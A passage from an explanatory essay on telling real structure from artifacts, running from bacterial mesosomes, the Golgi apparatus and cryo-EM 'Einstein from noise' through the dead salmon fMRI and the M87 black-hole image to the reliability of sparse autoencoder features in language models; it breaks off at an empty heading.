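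Experimenters can sometimes break the circle by testing a technique on something they already understand. Weber's critics gave the aluminium bars small jolts of known energy and found that their own way of analysing the signal detected the jolts better than his. Collins replied that this helps only if a gravitational wave affects a bar much as a jolt does. His objection is reasonable, and it applies to bacteria too. Freeze-fracture showed mesosomes in 72 per cent of cells fixed with glutaraldehyde, but if mesosomes in unfixed cells break differently, as Higgins and Daneo-Moore believed, the technique could still miss them there.

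Culp's solution was to look for agreement between independent techniques. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her example, DNA sequencing. One method uses chemicals to break DNA at particular letters, while another copies the DNA with an enzyme and stops the copying at particular letters. The reasoning behind each method could be circular, but two methods this different would be very unlikely to produce the same wrong sequence.

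It can also help to work out exactly how the disputed technique would have to be failing, and then use another that can't fail in that way. Frozen sections served this purpose for the mesosome. There was only a little evidence that freezing itself destroys mesosomes. Chilling cells before fixation had reduced the share with mesosomes in thin sections from 70 to 50 per cent, far too small a drop to explain the near absence of mesosomes from unfixed cells, including those that Higgins and Daneo-Moore had frozen without chilling them first.

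### Three readings of the same history

In 1993, the historian Nicolas Rasmussen used the mesosome to argue that agreement between techniques is not a reliable guide to what is real. Culp's *Defending Robustness* (1994) summarizes his argument. For about 15 years, microscopists treated images from various preparation techniques as evidence for mesosomes, and then concluded that those techniques had produced the mesosomes. Agreement had not helped them choose between conflicting observations. Rasmussen thought they had instead judged experiments by their results, much as physicists did in Collins's account of gravitational waves.

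The record supports this reading. Microscopists had used different fixatives and species, had seen mesosomes in frozen as well as embedded cells, and had collected bubbles of the right size from broken cells. Most of these techniques involved a fixative, so they could easily have shared an error, even though a list of them drawn up in 1970 would have looked impressive. The mesosome therefore seems a good example of what Wimsatt called illusory robustness. It shows that scientists can easily overestimate how independent their techniques are, which is a more limited conclusion than Rasmussen's.

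Culp replied that the standard of agreement had worked. On her account, biologists accepted mesosomes while varied evidence seemed to support them, and rejected them once the evidence against them became more robust. This fits the evidence in 1983, when freeze-fracture and frozen sections both counted against the mesosome, but it fits the evidence in 1974 less well. A simple count of techniques in 1974 would have favored mesosomes, because they appeared in thin sections with two fixatives, in frozen cells with the same two, and in unfixed cells with glycerol. Only freeze-fracture without fixative or glycerol counted against them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody has a measure of robustness that determines how much each of these should count. Culp could fairly answer that techniques that share a fixative should not count separately, but a microscopist would need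 to know what fixatives do to cells before applying that rule.

Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, argues that microscopists relied mainly on this knowledge. In what he calls *reliable process reasoning*, scientists trust data when they have grounds to think that the process that produced the data represents things faithfully. They stopped believing in mesosomes when experiments showed that fixatives damage membranes. He even thinks that if they had relied on robustness, they would never have accepted mesosomes. Rasmussen thought that the techniques did agree for years, so the two disagree about the history as well as the philosophy. They may differ partly over whether two preparations that both begin with osmium count as different techniques.

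The paper on frozen sections is close to Hudson's description. Its case for the images depends on what the procedure leaves out and on being able to recognize knife damage. But Higgins and Daneo-Moore also reasoned about reliable processes in 1974 when they explained why freeze-fracture might miss mesosomes, and they reached the wrong conclusion. Reliable process reasoning depends on the quality of the evidence about the process, and part of that evidence came from comparing techniques. Hudson and Culp may therefore disagree more about theory than about what a microscopist should do.

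Marcel Weber offers a simpler account, which seems to fit the experiments best. In his view, the microbiologists used ordinary causal reasoning to show that fixatives make mesosomes appear. They took similar cells, fixed some and not others, kept everything else as similar as possible, and looked for a difference. Nanninga did this in 1971, and Higgins and Daneo-Moore did it by counting mesosomes. The comparison showed that the fixative mattered, but not whether it created mesosomes or made existing ones visible. Another technique helped answer that question.

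The philosophers continued the argument into the 2000s. Rasmussen held that the microbiologists' methods changed too much over the years to fit any one rule, while Hudson reread the same papers and found a consistent method. Nanninga, whose own work was part of the dispute, remarks that epistemologists "disagree about thinking about science".

A few biologists still defend the mesosome. Li, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Mesosomes associated with hydrogen peroxide in bacteria*, describe it as a real and distinctive bacterial structure. Similar folds also appear in bacteria treated with antibiotics. In *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont*, researchers grew *Bacillus subtilis* for 12 hours with or without diaphorin, which slows its growth. They often saw mesosome-like folds in the treated cells, but the folds were not conspicuous in the untreated ones. The researchers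 accept that fixatives can produce mesosomes, but they take the difference between the two groups as a sign that diaphorin damages membranes. Folds produced by fixation can therefore still help to identify damaged cells.

### The opposite mistake

In 1898 the Italian anatomist Camillo Golgi described a network inside nerve cells that he had treated with metal salts. The salts blackened the network and left most of the cell pale. Other microscopists found something similar in many kinds of cell, but the stain was unpredictable, and the structure looked like a net in some cells and like separate flakes or drops in others. The structure, now called the Golgi apparatus, was also very hard to see in living cells. Microscopists therefore had sensible reasons to doubt that it was real, and they argued about it for half a century.

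George Palade and Albert Claude of the Rockefeller Institute argued in two 1949 papers that the Golgi apparatus was an artifact. Some fatty substances form layered tubes and whorls, called myelin figures, on contact with water or dilute alcohol. Palade and Claude showed that fatty droplets in cells could form these figures during preparation, and that the figures looked like the Golgi apparatus after staining. They concluded that Golgi and his successors had been staining myelin figures.

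Palade and Claude's experiments showed that preparation could produce something that looked like the Golgi apparatus, but not that it had done so in the cells other people had described. Evans and Maunder's experiment with schoolboys had the same limitation, although they turned out to be right about Mars. Palade and Claude would have had a stronger case if they had prevented myelin figures from forming and found that the Golgi apparatus disappeared too. Nanninga did roughly this for the mesosome when he left out the fixative.

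Electron microscopists soon concluded that the Golgi apparatus was real. In 1954 Albert Dalton and Marie Felix published pictures of it as a stack of flattened sacs surrounded by small bubbles, which did not look much like fatty droplets. Palade changed his mind, and in the 1960s he and his colleagues helped show what the apparatus does. They briefly supplied pancreas cells with radioactive amino acids, fixed samples at different times, and found that newly made proteins passed through the Golgi apparatus on their way to storage granules.

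Dalton and Felix had also fixed their cells with osmium tetroxide. Their pictures of the Golgi apparatus and the pictures of the mesosome a few years later both showed folded membranes in osmium-fixed sections, and both structures seemed to have a regular form. The pictures alone would have given little reason to trust one more than the other. The difference became clearer when biologists separated Golgi membranes from the rest of the cell and found characteristic enzymes in them, which they never convincingly did for the mesosome. Much later, they attached fluorescent labels to Golgi proteins and watched the apparatus in living cells, without any fixative.

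### A lattice that was partly there

In the 1970s Keith Porter, another pioneer of electron microscopy, proposed that a fine three-dimensional lattice fills the space between the larger structures of animal cells. He called its strands microtrabeculae. He had seen them with a high-voltage microscope, whose electrons can pass through a whole cell, so he did not have to cut cells into sections. In a 1979 paper, John Wolosewick and Porter reported similar lattices in cells they had prepared in several different ways, and concluded that the lattice was real rather than an artifact.

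Most cell biologists now regard the lattice as a product of preparation, so agreement among preparations misled researchers here as well. But the evidence against it was less clear than the evidence against the mesosome. Bridgman and Reese, in *The structure of cytoplasm in directly frozen cultured cells*, froze frog cells without fixing them first, then replaced the ice with a solvent at low temperature. In thin regions, where ice had done no damage, they found a dense, highly connected meshwork of filaments in a finely granular background. Porter was probably right that there was a meshwork, but the preparation had changed its appearance, and he mistook the altered version for a new part of the cell.

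## What did tests on blank specimens and known objects reveal?

Nanninga found out what fixatives did to bacteria by comparing fixed cells with unfixed ones. In 1899, two biologists had run early blank controls by applying fixatives to plain protein with no cell structure.

### Networks in egg white

In the late nineteenth century, the living substance of a cell looked almost empty through a microscope until biologists fixed and stained it, so they learned most of what they knew about its fine structure from dead cells. *Modern Biology*, an 1893 article in *The Hospital*, admitted that this was a serious difficulty and compared good fixation to burning a newspaper so that the print stays legible on the ash.

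Many biologists thought a fine network ran through the cell. In *Structure of Protoplasm*, an 1891 lecture, Heitzmann claimed to have discovered it in 1873. He had seen separate granules at magnifications of up to about 600 times, and delicate threads joining them at 800 to 1,000 times.

In 1899 the German botanist Alfred Fischer and the English physiologist William Bate Hardy separately treated protein solutions, such as egg white, with the fixatives biologists used on cells. The solutions were uniform, yet they set into granules and networks that looked much like the structures in fixed cells, according to *Native aggregation as a cause of origin of temporary cellular structures*. The form of these granules and networks depended on the fixative, its strength, the temperature and the amount of protein.

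These experiments showed that a network in a fixed cell is weak evidence of one in the living cell, because a fixative makes a network out of egg white just as readily. They did not settle whether living cells had networks. *Native aggregation* adds that structures could also appear in a clear part of a living cell when the cell became active, so biologists couldn't attribute every structure to fixatives. Much later, Bridgman and Reese found a meshwork of filaments in cells they had frozen without fixing.

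### Pictures made by averaging

Biologists now study many proteins by cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM), which avoids fixatives by freezing the molecules in a thin layer of ice. Electrons damage the molecules, so biologists have to use very few, which makes each picture extremely noisy. *Robustness of signal detection in cryo-electron microscopy via a bi-objective-function approach* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) puts the signal-to-noise ratio at 0.005 to 0.05, which means the noise is 20 to 200 times as strong as the signal.

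Averaging many pictures solves this problem because the molecule is the same in every picture, while the noise varies. TU Delft's *Single-Particle Analysis* explains that the signal-to-noise ratio grows with the square root of the number of pictures. An average of 10,000 pictures has a hundredth of the random variation of a single one. Researchers often use hundreds of thousands.

The pictures must be aligned before they can be averaged, but the molecules lie in the ice at unknown positions and angles. Software therefore shifts and rotates each picture to match, as closely as possible, a template, which is a first guess at what the molecule looks like.

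### Einstein from noise

Aligning pictures to a template can make the template appear in the result. The simplest template is a black square with one white dot. Suppose a researcher has pictures of 100 × 100 pixels that contain only random noise, with a mean brightness of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each picture matches the template best when it is shifted to put its brightest pixel on the dot. The brightest of 10,000 random pixels has a value of about 3.85.

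After the researcher aligns and averages 1,000 pictures, the dot still has a brightness of about 3.85, but the random variation of the other pixels has shrunk to 1 ÷ √1,000, or about 0.03. The average shows a bright dot on an almost even background, though no picture contained one. With 100,000 pictures, the variation shrinks to 0.003 and the false dot looks even more convincing.

A portrait works in the same way. For each possible shift ℓ, the software multiplies the noise picture *n* by the shifted template *x*, pixel by pixel, and adds up the results:

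score(ℓ) = Σ *n*ᵣ *x*ᵣ₋ℓ

When alignment software compares an image of pure noise with a template, it keeps the shift with the highest score, where the noise happens to look most like the template. Maxim Shatsky and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in 2009, using a photograph of Einstein as the template. Their figure, reprinted in *Blob-ology and biology of cryo-EM*, shows his face appearing in the average of 1,000 aligned images of pure noise.

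*Einstein from Noise* (Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory, 2024) explains why the face returns. Any picture is a sum of waves, and the phase of each wave determines where its crests fall. Edges and outlines depend mostly on these phases. When the aligned noise pictures are averaged, the phases of the average converge to those of the template, with a mean squared error inversely proportional to the number of pictures. The strengths of the waves may differ from the template's, so the average resembles the portrait but isn't an exact copy.

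Yin and Ling (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, also conclude that more observations can make the imposed structure more stable without removing the bias. Their model is closer to real cryo-EM, with rotations and flat projections of solid objects.

### The HIV envelope protein

HIV enters cells using a surface protein made of three identical parts, and vaccine designers want to know the protein's shape. In *Subunit organization of the membrane-bound HIV-1 envelope glycoprotein trimer* (2012), Youdong Mao and colleagues mapped it at a resolution of about 11 ångströms (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre) and described it as a cage around an empty space. In 2013 they published a sharper map, at 6 ångströms.

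Other specialists doubted that the pictures contained the protein at all. Henderson (2013), in *Avoiding the pitfalls of single particle cryo-electron microscopy*, warned that someone can honestly believe they have photographed a molecule when they have recorded mostly noise. If they then use a template to pick out molecules in the pictures, the final map resembles the template. van Heel (2013), in *Finding trimeric HIV-1 envelope glycoproteins in random noise*, complained that Mao's team had not explained in its papers how it picked its molecules. He also reported finding the HIV protein in a blank control made of random noise.

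Mao's side argued that it had a check against this. Mao, Castillo-Menendez and Sodroski (2013), in *Dual-target function validation of single-particle selection from low-contrast cryo-electron micrographs*, picked molecules with a template, then tested the selection with a second calculation based on maximum likelihood. The second calculation weights all positions for each picture by their probability instead of choosing the best one. The two calculations differ mathematically, so a bias from the template should not appear in both in the same way.

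The group later tested this argument on simulated noise. Wang and colleagues, including Mao, used the HIV protein as a template to pick "molecules" from the noise, then ran the second calculation. They found that the template's influence did not necessarily carry over, particularly if the second calculation started from a featureless blob. But the method became unreliable at a signal-to-noise ratio of about 0.005, within the range they gave for real pictures. The result also depended on the starting image, so the second calculation is a less independent check than it first appears. *Expectation-maximization for low-SNR multi-reference alignment* (2025) extends the analysis of Einstein from noise to likelihood calculations of this kind.

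Van Heel's control showed only that Mao's map could have come from noise. Stronger evidence against the map came from three papers in October 2013. The Scientist reported that the papers found similar structures, which contradicted the central cavity in Mao's map. One team's abstract, reproduced on Proteopedia, puts three helices at the core of the protein. According to NRAMM's *HIV Envelope Trimer*, researchers had solved the structure independently by cryo-EM and by X-ray crystallography, which infers a structure from how a crystal scatters X-rays. This argument is similar to Skaer's about platelets, but Mao had studied a precursor that the cell had not yet cut into its working parts, while the crystal contained the cut protein without its membrane anchor. The two could differ somewhat, but this seems unlikely to explain an empty core.

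### Comparing two halves of the data

Researchers can reduce the risk of building structure out of noise by splitting their pictures into two equal sets, making a map from each set separately, and comparing the maps at each level of detail. Both maps should show the molecule, but their noise should differ, so fine detail that comes from noise won't match.

If a half-map contains signal of strength *S* and noise of strength *N*, the expected correlation between the halves is

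*S* ÷ (*S* + *N*)

Many researchers report a map's resolution as the point where the correlation between its two half-maps falls to 0.143, or one seventh. At that point, the noise in each half-map is six times as strong as the signal. Averaging the two cuts the noise to three times the signal, so the full map's correlation with the true structure is √(1 ÷ (1 + 3)) = 0.5.

Comparing the halves works only if they do not share errors. Suppose someone divides 1,000 noise pictures into two sets of 500 and aligns both to the same white dot. Both averages show the dot, so the halves match even though the original pictures contain no dot. If each half instead starts from its own random guess, the false dots fall in different places.

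Van Heel noted that Mao's papers repeatedly emphasized their "gold standard" method, the cryo-EM term for processing the halves separately. If Mao's team had used one template to pick all its molecules before dividing them, both halves would have carried the same bias. *Structure from Noise* (2025) shows how structure can arise from pure noise during picking. Henderson also warned that a shared mask can create false agreement. A mask sets everything outside a chosen outline to zero, so two noisy maps cut to the same outline look more alike.

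Henderson recommended another test, in which the researcher photographs each molecule twice, tilting the specimen by a known angle in between. The software's two estimates of the molecule's orientation should differ by that angle. The test checks the disputed molecules themselves, and a picture of pure noise should fail it.

In *High-resolution noise substitution to measure overfitting and validate resolution*, Chen, McMullan and colleagues (2013) replaced the fine detail in a specimen's images with noise, which served as a blank, and repeated the processing. Any agreement between the two halves of the data at that level of detail must then come from the procedure. They remark that researchers had been reluctant to use the main safeguards because these gave lower estimates of resolution.

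### The dead salmon

A brain scan can also produce structure from noise, because analyzing it involves thousands of separate tests. Functional MRI divides the head into small boxes (voxels) and measures a signal related to blood oxygen in each. Researchers then test each voxel to see whether the signal changes during a task.

Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a salmon that "was not alive at the time of scanning" and reported the results in a 2009 conference poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They showed the salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it to determine what the people were feeling. They counted a voxel as active if chance alone would produce such a large difference in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tests, and ignored groups of fewer than three voxels. Sixteen of the 8,064 voxels met these criteria, including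 a cluster in the brain cavity.

Chance alone should make about 8 voxels pass (8,064 × 0.001). Sixteen is twice that, but neighbouring voxels share noise, partly because the software blurs the images, so false positives tend to cluster. The team then applied two standard corrections. The first limits the chance of even one false positive in the whole scan. Its simplest form, the Bonferroni correction, sets each voxel's threshold at 0.05 ÷ 8,064, or about 1 in 160,000. Bennett and colleagues used a version that allows for the shared noise. The second correction limits the proportion of reported voxels that are false positives, usually to 5 per cent. Eight expected false positives out of 16 would be 50 per cent. Neither correction left any active voxels, even when the team relaxed both limits to 25 per cent.

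In a fuller article, Bennett and colleagues reported that 193 of 260 relevant papers published in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 corrected for multiple tests, compared with only 9 of 42 posters at one conference session. The salmon result shows that the threshold used for the uncorrected findings could not rule out chance. It does not show that those findings were false, since a strong effect would survive correction.

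The article also points out an error that correction doesn't remove. If researchers select voxels because they correlate strongly with some trait, then use the same data to measure the correlation, the figure will be too high. They need fresh data for the measurement, much as Skaer needed a rule for recognizing dots before he compared his pictures.

Corrections can fail too, because they depend on assumptions about the noise. In 2016 Anders Eklund and colleagues tested standard software by analysing scans of 499 resting people as if they had been doing tasks. One common kind of analysis produced false positives up to 70 per cent of the time, rather than the expected 5 per cent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" for any full analysis that finds an explanation in a system known to lack the relevant mechanism, such as an untrained neural network.

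### The ring in M87

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) team had to make its test objects on a computer, because nobody can observe the centre of a galaxy with its black hole removed. In April 2017 the team used linked radio telescopes around the world, up to about 10,700 kilometres apart, to observe the centre of the galaxy M87 at a wavelength of 1.3 millimetres. By the formula λ/*D*, such an instrument can separate details about 25 microarcseconds apart (a microarcsecond is a millionth of an arcsecond). The published image shows a ring about 42 microarcseconds across, less than twice that separation. Relative to the size of the ring, Galileo's best surviving lens resolved finer detail when pointed at Saturn.

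Each pair of telescopes measures one pattern of stripes in the image, much as each pair of beams does in Abbe's microscope. Five sites could see M87, giving ten pairs, and the Earth's rotation slowly changed the stripes that each pair measured. Many patterns were still missing, so many different images would fit the data, and software had to choose among them. One method, CLEAN, builds the image out of bright points and subtracts the false pattern that each point creates. Another, regularized maximum likelihood, searches for an image that fits the data and has chosen properties, such as smoothness.

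Four teams separately made the first images of M87. According to *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019), they could not discuss their images or even which telescopes might have produced poor data. Two teams focused on maximum likelihood methods and two mainly on the CLEAN algorithm. They compared results after seven weeks, and *Why Do You Think It is a Black Hole?* (2021) reports that all four teams' images showed a crescent with a dark centre.

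This makes an error by a single team or program unlikely, but all four teams used the same observations, with the same stripes missing. They worked in secret, so they couldn't copy one another, but they all knew that theorists had predicted a dark "shadow". Their agreement was still informative, because people who analyse the same data don't always agree. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a well-known brain-scan study in which research groups reached different results from one dataset.

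Before the observations, the EHT team held practice challenges in which people made images from synthetic data and compared them with the true picture. For M87, the team simulated observations of a ring, a crescent, a filled disc and a pair of blobs. It tried tens of thousands of combinations of software settings and kept those that recovered all four shapes well enough. The disc and the blobs were important because settings that put a hole in every image would have failed on them. The settings that passed produced a ring when the team applied them to the M87 data. The synthetic data served the same purpose as Nobert's ruled plates, but the team knew the true picture without having to trust a secret ruling machine.

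The astronomers Makoto Miyoshi, Yoshiaki Kato and Junichiro Makino reanalysed the EHT's public data on M87 in 2022 and found a bright core and a jet, but no ring. They argued that the array had no pairs of telescopes about 6,700 kilometres apart as seen from M87, so it could not measure stripes about 40 microarcseconds apart. They thought this gap, together with too narrow a field of view, had created a ring of about that size. They reported that they could produce a ring from simulated data of a single point. They also objected that the EHT team had chosen its settings by how well they recovered model images, without checking what images the same settings produced from noise.

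The EHT team replied that Miyoshi and colleagues had misunderstood its data and methods, and that independent groups had recovered the ring from the same data. Because those groups used the same data, they faced the same gaps. The team gave a better answer in 2024, when it published observations from 2018 that included an additional telescope in Greenland. The ring was the same size, although its brightest part had moved. The extra telescope only partly changed the gaps, but a false ring would be less likely to survive that change, so the ring is probably real. Miyoshi's objection about the settings is still reasonable, because the four test shapes did not include a point or a blank.

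The EHT again used separate teams when it studied the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. *First Sagittarius A* Event Horizon Telescope Results. III* (2023) reports that the teams were not comfortable submitting only one image or movie each, so the organizers let each team submit three.

### Blanks and known objects catch different errors

Blank controls can show that a procedure finds things that are not there, but not that it misses things, since a broken scanner that never reports any activity would pass every time. Known objects can show that a procedure misses or distorts structure, but a program that always draws a ring would pass a test on a ring. The EHT team's filled disc was useful because it was a known object without a hole, so it also served as a blank control for the hole.

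A false positive on one blank shows that a procedure can go wrong, but a clean result on one blank is only weak evidence that the procedure is reliable. If a procedure gives false positives at a rate *p*, the chance that *n* blanks all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the 95 per cent confidence level, ten clean blanks are compatible with a false-positive rate as high as 26 per cent, and it takes about 300 to lower that limit to 1 per cent. If the salmon had shown no activity, neuroscientists would have had almost no reason to trust their threshold.

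The blank also has to resemble the real specimen in everything except the structure researchers are looking for. Egg white lacks most of what a cell contains, and simulated noise lacks the dirt and uneven ice of a real cryo-EM picture. A dead salmon lacks the heartbeat, breathing and head movement that can create false signals in a scan of a living person.

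## What counts as an independent technique for a neural network?

Agreement between two methods of reading a neural network is evidence only against errors the methods don't share. Every such method does arithmetic on the same stored numbers, so no two differ as much as Skaer's electron and light microscopes. This matters less than it may seem, because Skaer's microscopes also shared a slice of platelet, and copying activations out of a network doesn't damage them the way a fixative damages a cell. But reading methods can share other sources of error, such as their training objective, the texts that researchers feed to the network, or the language model that names the features.

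### One method with different settings

The easiest comparison is between two sparse autoencoders that differ in one setting. Herschel learned something by changing the opening of his telescope because he knew how a false disc would respond. With a sparse autoencoder, the response depends on what its training minimises, which in a common design is

(squared error of the rewritten activations) + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

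The second term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its weight. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, use coloured shapes to explain how the penalty can merge features. Suppose a network stores "blue" and "square" as perpendicular directions of length 1. An autoencoder with six features, one for each of three colours and three shapes, represents a blue square with "blue" and "square" at strength 1 each, so the penalty is 2λ. An autoencoder with nine features can have one for every combination. Its "blue square" feature points halfway between the two directions and needs a strength of √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Both autoencoders reproduce the activations perfectly, but training favours the combined feature, even though the network stored colour and shape separately.

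Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The autoencoders' lists ranged from 768 to 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second-shortest list, 657 had no close counterpart in the shortest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smallest autoencoder tended to improve its reconstruction, so the shortest list had missed information. Longer lists contained features that were combinations of simpler ones. When the researchers trained another autoencoder on the 49,152 features of a long list, it split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and words starting with a capital E. They found no length at which a list was both complete and free of combinations, and they advise choosing the length that suits the task.

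The penalty can also stop a feature from activating on some of the words it should cover. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues consider the word "short". An autoencoder with one feature for "starts with S" and another for "short" would otherwise have to use both for this word, but it can lower the penalty by adding the S direction to its "short" feature and leaving "starts with S" inactive. A researcher who looks at examples that activate the "starts with S" feature will find only S-words, and won't notice that "short" is missing.

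Chanin and colleagues call this *absorption*. They tested the explanation on artificial data with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only with another. They also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in such cases, and they found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds published by others. Training therefore favours absorption whatever the seed, so comparing runs with different seeds is a poor way to detect it.

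### Different seeds

Researchers compare features from two runs by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. They often count a cosine of 0.7 or more as a match, an angle of at most about 45 degrees. The usual version of GPT-2 has 768 activations at the points where researchers read it. Among 16,384 random directions in that space, the nearest to a given feature would typically have a cosine of only about 0.14 with it, so matches hardly ever arise by chance.

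Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed. Two autoencoders trained on Meta's language model Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features each, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Autoencoders with fewer features, trained on the much smaller model Pythia 160M, shared 42 per cent. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the others. Many unmatched features had convincing labels, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

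Another group had matched features between neighbouring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of autoencoders called Gemma Scope. Gemma Scope's developers told Paulo and Belrose that they had started every autoencoder from the same seed. The matches therefore probably depended partly on this shared starting point, which nobody could have guessed from looking at the features.

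Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They also used Pythia 160M, and report a consistency of 0.80 between runs. This conflicts less with the 42 per cent than it seems to, because 0.80 is the average cosine between partners, not the share of features that match. Their lists were also half as long, and they chose the training settings that gave the highest consistency, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than a typical one. The average cosine also ranged widely, from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common.

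They also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. If an autoencoder uses at most *k* features at a time, reproduces its data perfectly and meets a further technical condition, a theorem says that the right data can make its features identifiable, apart from their order and scale. But the number of examples in the theorem is

*k* × [the number of ways to choose *k* features from the list]²

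For *k* = 3 and a list of 16, the theorem requires 940,800 examples. For 64 features out of 16,384, a realistic setting, the number required has more than 360 digits. Fewer examples may well be enough in practice, as they were in the small artificial case that Song and colleagues tried, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that for a real language model.

Low agreement doesn't always mean that the features are wrong, either. In another artificial test, Song and colleagues gave an autoencoder room for 160 features when the data contained 80. Its features included close matches for the true ones (average cosine 0.95), but separate runs agreed with each other only at 0.77 because the extra room let each run learn a different selection of near-copies.

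Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared in the other 95. They call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. About half were stable and a tenth unstable. The unstable features were mostly rare and responded to things like word fragments and punctuation, and removing them had little effect. More training reduced their share only to about 8 per cent.

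Their main finding is that unstable features are less random than they look. Different runs can describe the same region of the activations with different sets of directions. Suppose three features in one run point along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and three features in another run point along

(⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔)

Each set consists of three perpendicular directions, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But no direction in one set has a cosine above ⅔ with any direction in the other, so none of the features match by the usual threshold. Gerasimov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2, where a region fitted to the unstable features of one run captured those of another run almost as well. They don't claim that this explains every unstable feature.

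The kind of autoencoder also affects the result. The autoencoders in the table have the same number of features and use about 60 at a time.

| Kind of autoencoder | Variation in activations explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on feature strengths | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Learned threshold for each feature (JumpReLU) | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Only the 64 strongest features kept (TopK) | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

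The most consistent autoencoder reproduces the activations least well. Chanin and colleagues used this kind of autoencoder to demonstrate absorption on artificial data. Someone who chose a method only for its consistency might therefore choose one that makes the same mistake every time.

Even the 96 runs with "independent seeds" are not fully independent, because Gerasimov and colleagues gave them the same data in the same order. Studies of consistency often share criteria too. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adopts Paulo and Belrose's matching procedure and their threshold of 0.7. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but chose 0.4 for a Gemma model after looking at the data. A common threshold makes studies easier to compare, but agreement on 0.7 is not evidence that it is the right threshold.

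### Different methods on one network

A probe and a sparse autoencoder have less in common than two autoencoders do, because a probe learns from labelled examples and needs no sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues compared the two methods by prompting Gemma 2 2B for the first letter of a word and using each method to read that letter from the activations. None of the Gemma Scope autoencoders did as well as the probes. One autoencoder feature for "starts with S" scored 0.81 on a scale where 1 means that it responds to every S-word and nothing else. It missed "short", which the probe classified correctly.

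The researchers looked at the feature for the word "short". Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the figure for the main S feature. But on this word it was about five times as strong, so it added roughly as much of the S direction. Removing it damaged the network's answer far more than removing any other feature. Removing only the part of it that did not lie along the probe's direction had no significant effect, so the S information for this word was in the "short" feature.

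All three methods used the network's activations and the same kind of prompt. The researchers had also picked the main S feature because it was the one closest to the probe, so those two were expected to be similar. But the probe was independent of the autoencoder in the way that mattered, because its training gave it no reason to absorb "starts with S" into "short". The correct answer was also clear from the word's spelling, without examining the network. A researcher looking for a concept that nobody has labelled would have neither a probe nor an independent answer to check against.

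Other pairs of methods are more similar than they sound. Patching, for example, shares a weakness with *attribution* methods, which estimate how much each part of a network contributes to the output, often from how steeply the output changes when the part changes slightly. Suppose two parts each have an activation of 4, and the score for "car" is their sum, up to a maximum of 4. The score stays at 4 whether one part is patched with a zero or changed slightly, so both methods would rate each part as unimportant. Yet setting both parts to zero reduces the score to zero. Both methods miss this because they change only one part at a time.

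*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this kind of redundancy *overdetermination* and argues that it is common in neural networks. If several pathways are each enough to produce a behaviour, two methods can find different circuits that are both sufficient. The same position paper cites exhaustive studies of very small networks that found many incompatible explanations of one behaviour. Disagreement between methods is therefore difficult to interpret. Comparisons between studies are also difficult to interpret. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) conclude from 138 studies that differences in design and evaluation complicate any assessment of how well sparse autoencoders work.

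### The same model writes the labels

Researchers can't read tens of thousands of features by hand, so they often ask a language model to write the labels. Leask and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini label features, and then label the parts that their second autoencoder had split those features into. To test the labels, they showed it the labels of a feature's parts and asked it to pick that feature's label from five options. It picked correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. But it had written the labels for the parts after reading its own labels for the features. If it had mislabelled a porthole feature as "wheel", it could have labelled one of the parts "round vehicle parts" and still matched the two correctly.

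Some tests compare the labels with a measurement that the labelling model wasn't given. Song and colleagues asked a language model to rate how similar the labels of two features were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine similarity below about 0.11 averaged 1.7, and pairs above about 0.58 averaged 8.3. Gerasimov and colleagues found that GPT-5 distinguished stable from unstable features with 88 per cent accuracy using only their labels. In both cases the labels predicted the measurement, so they contain information about the features. Individual labels could still be wrong, because a model that regularly labelled portholes as wheels would give similar wrong labels to similar features.

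A better test is whether a label predicts which new texts will activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose ran such a test with 100 texts that activated the feature and 100 that didn't. Features that reappeared across many seeds scored higher on average, but some that appeared in a single run also scored well. A good score is a reason to trust the label as a description of the feature, but not to expect another autoencoder to find that feature.

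### Different networks

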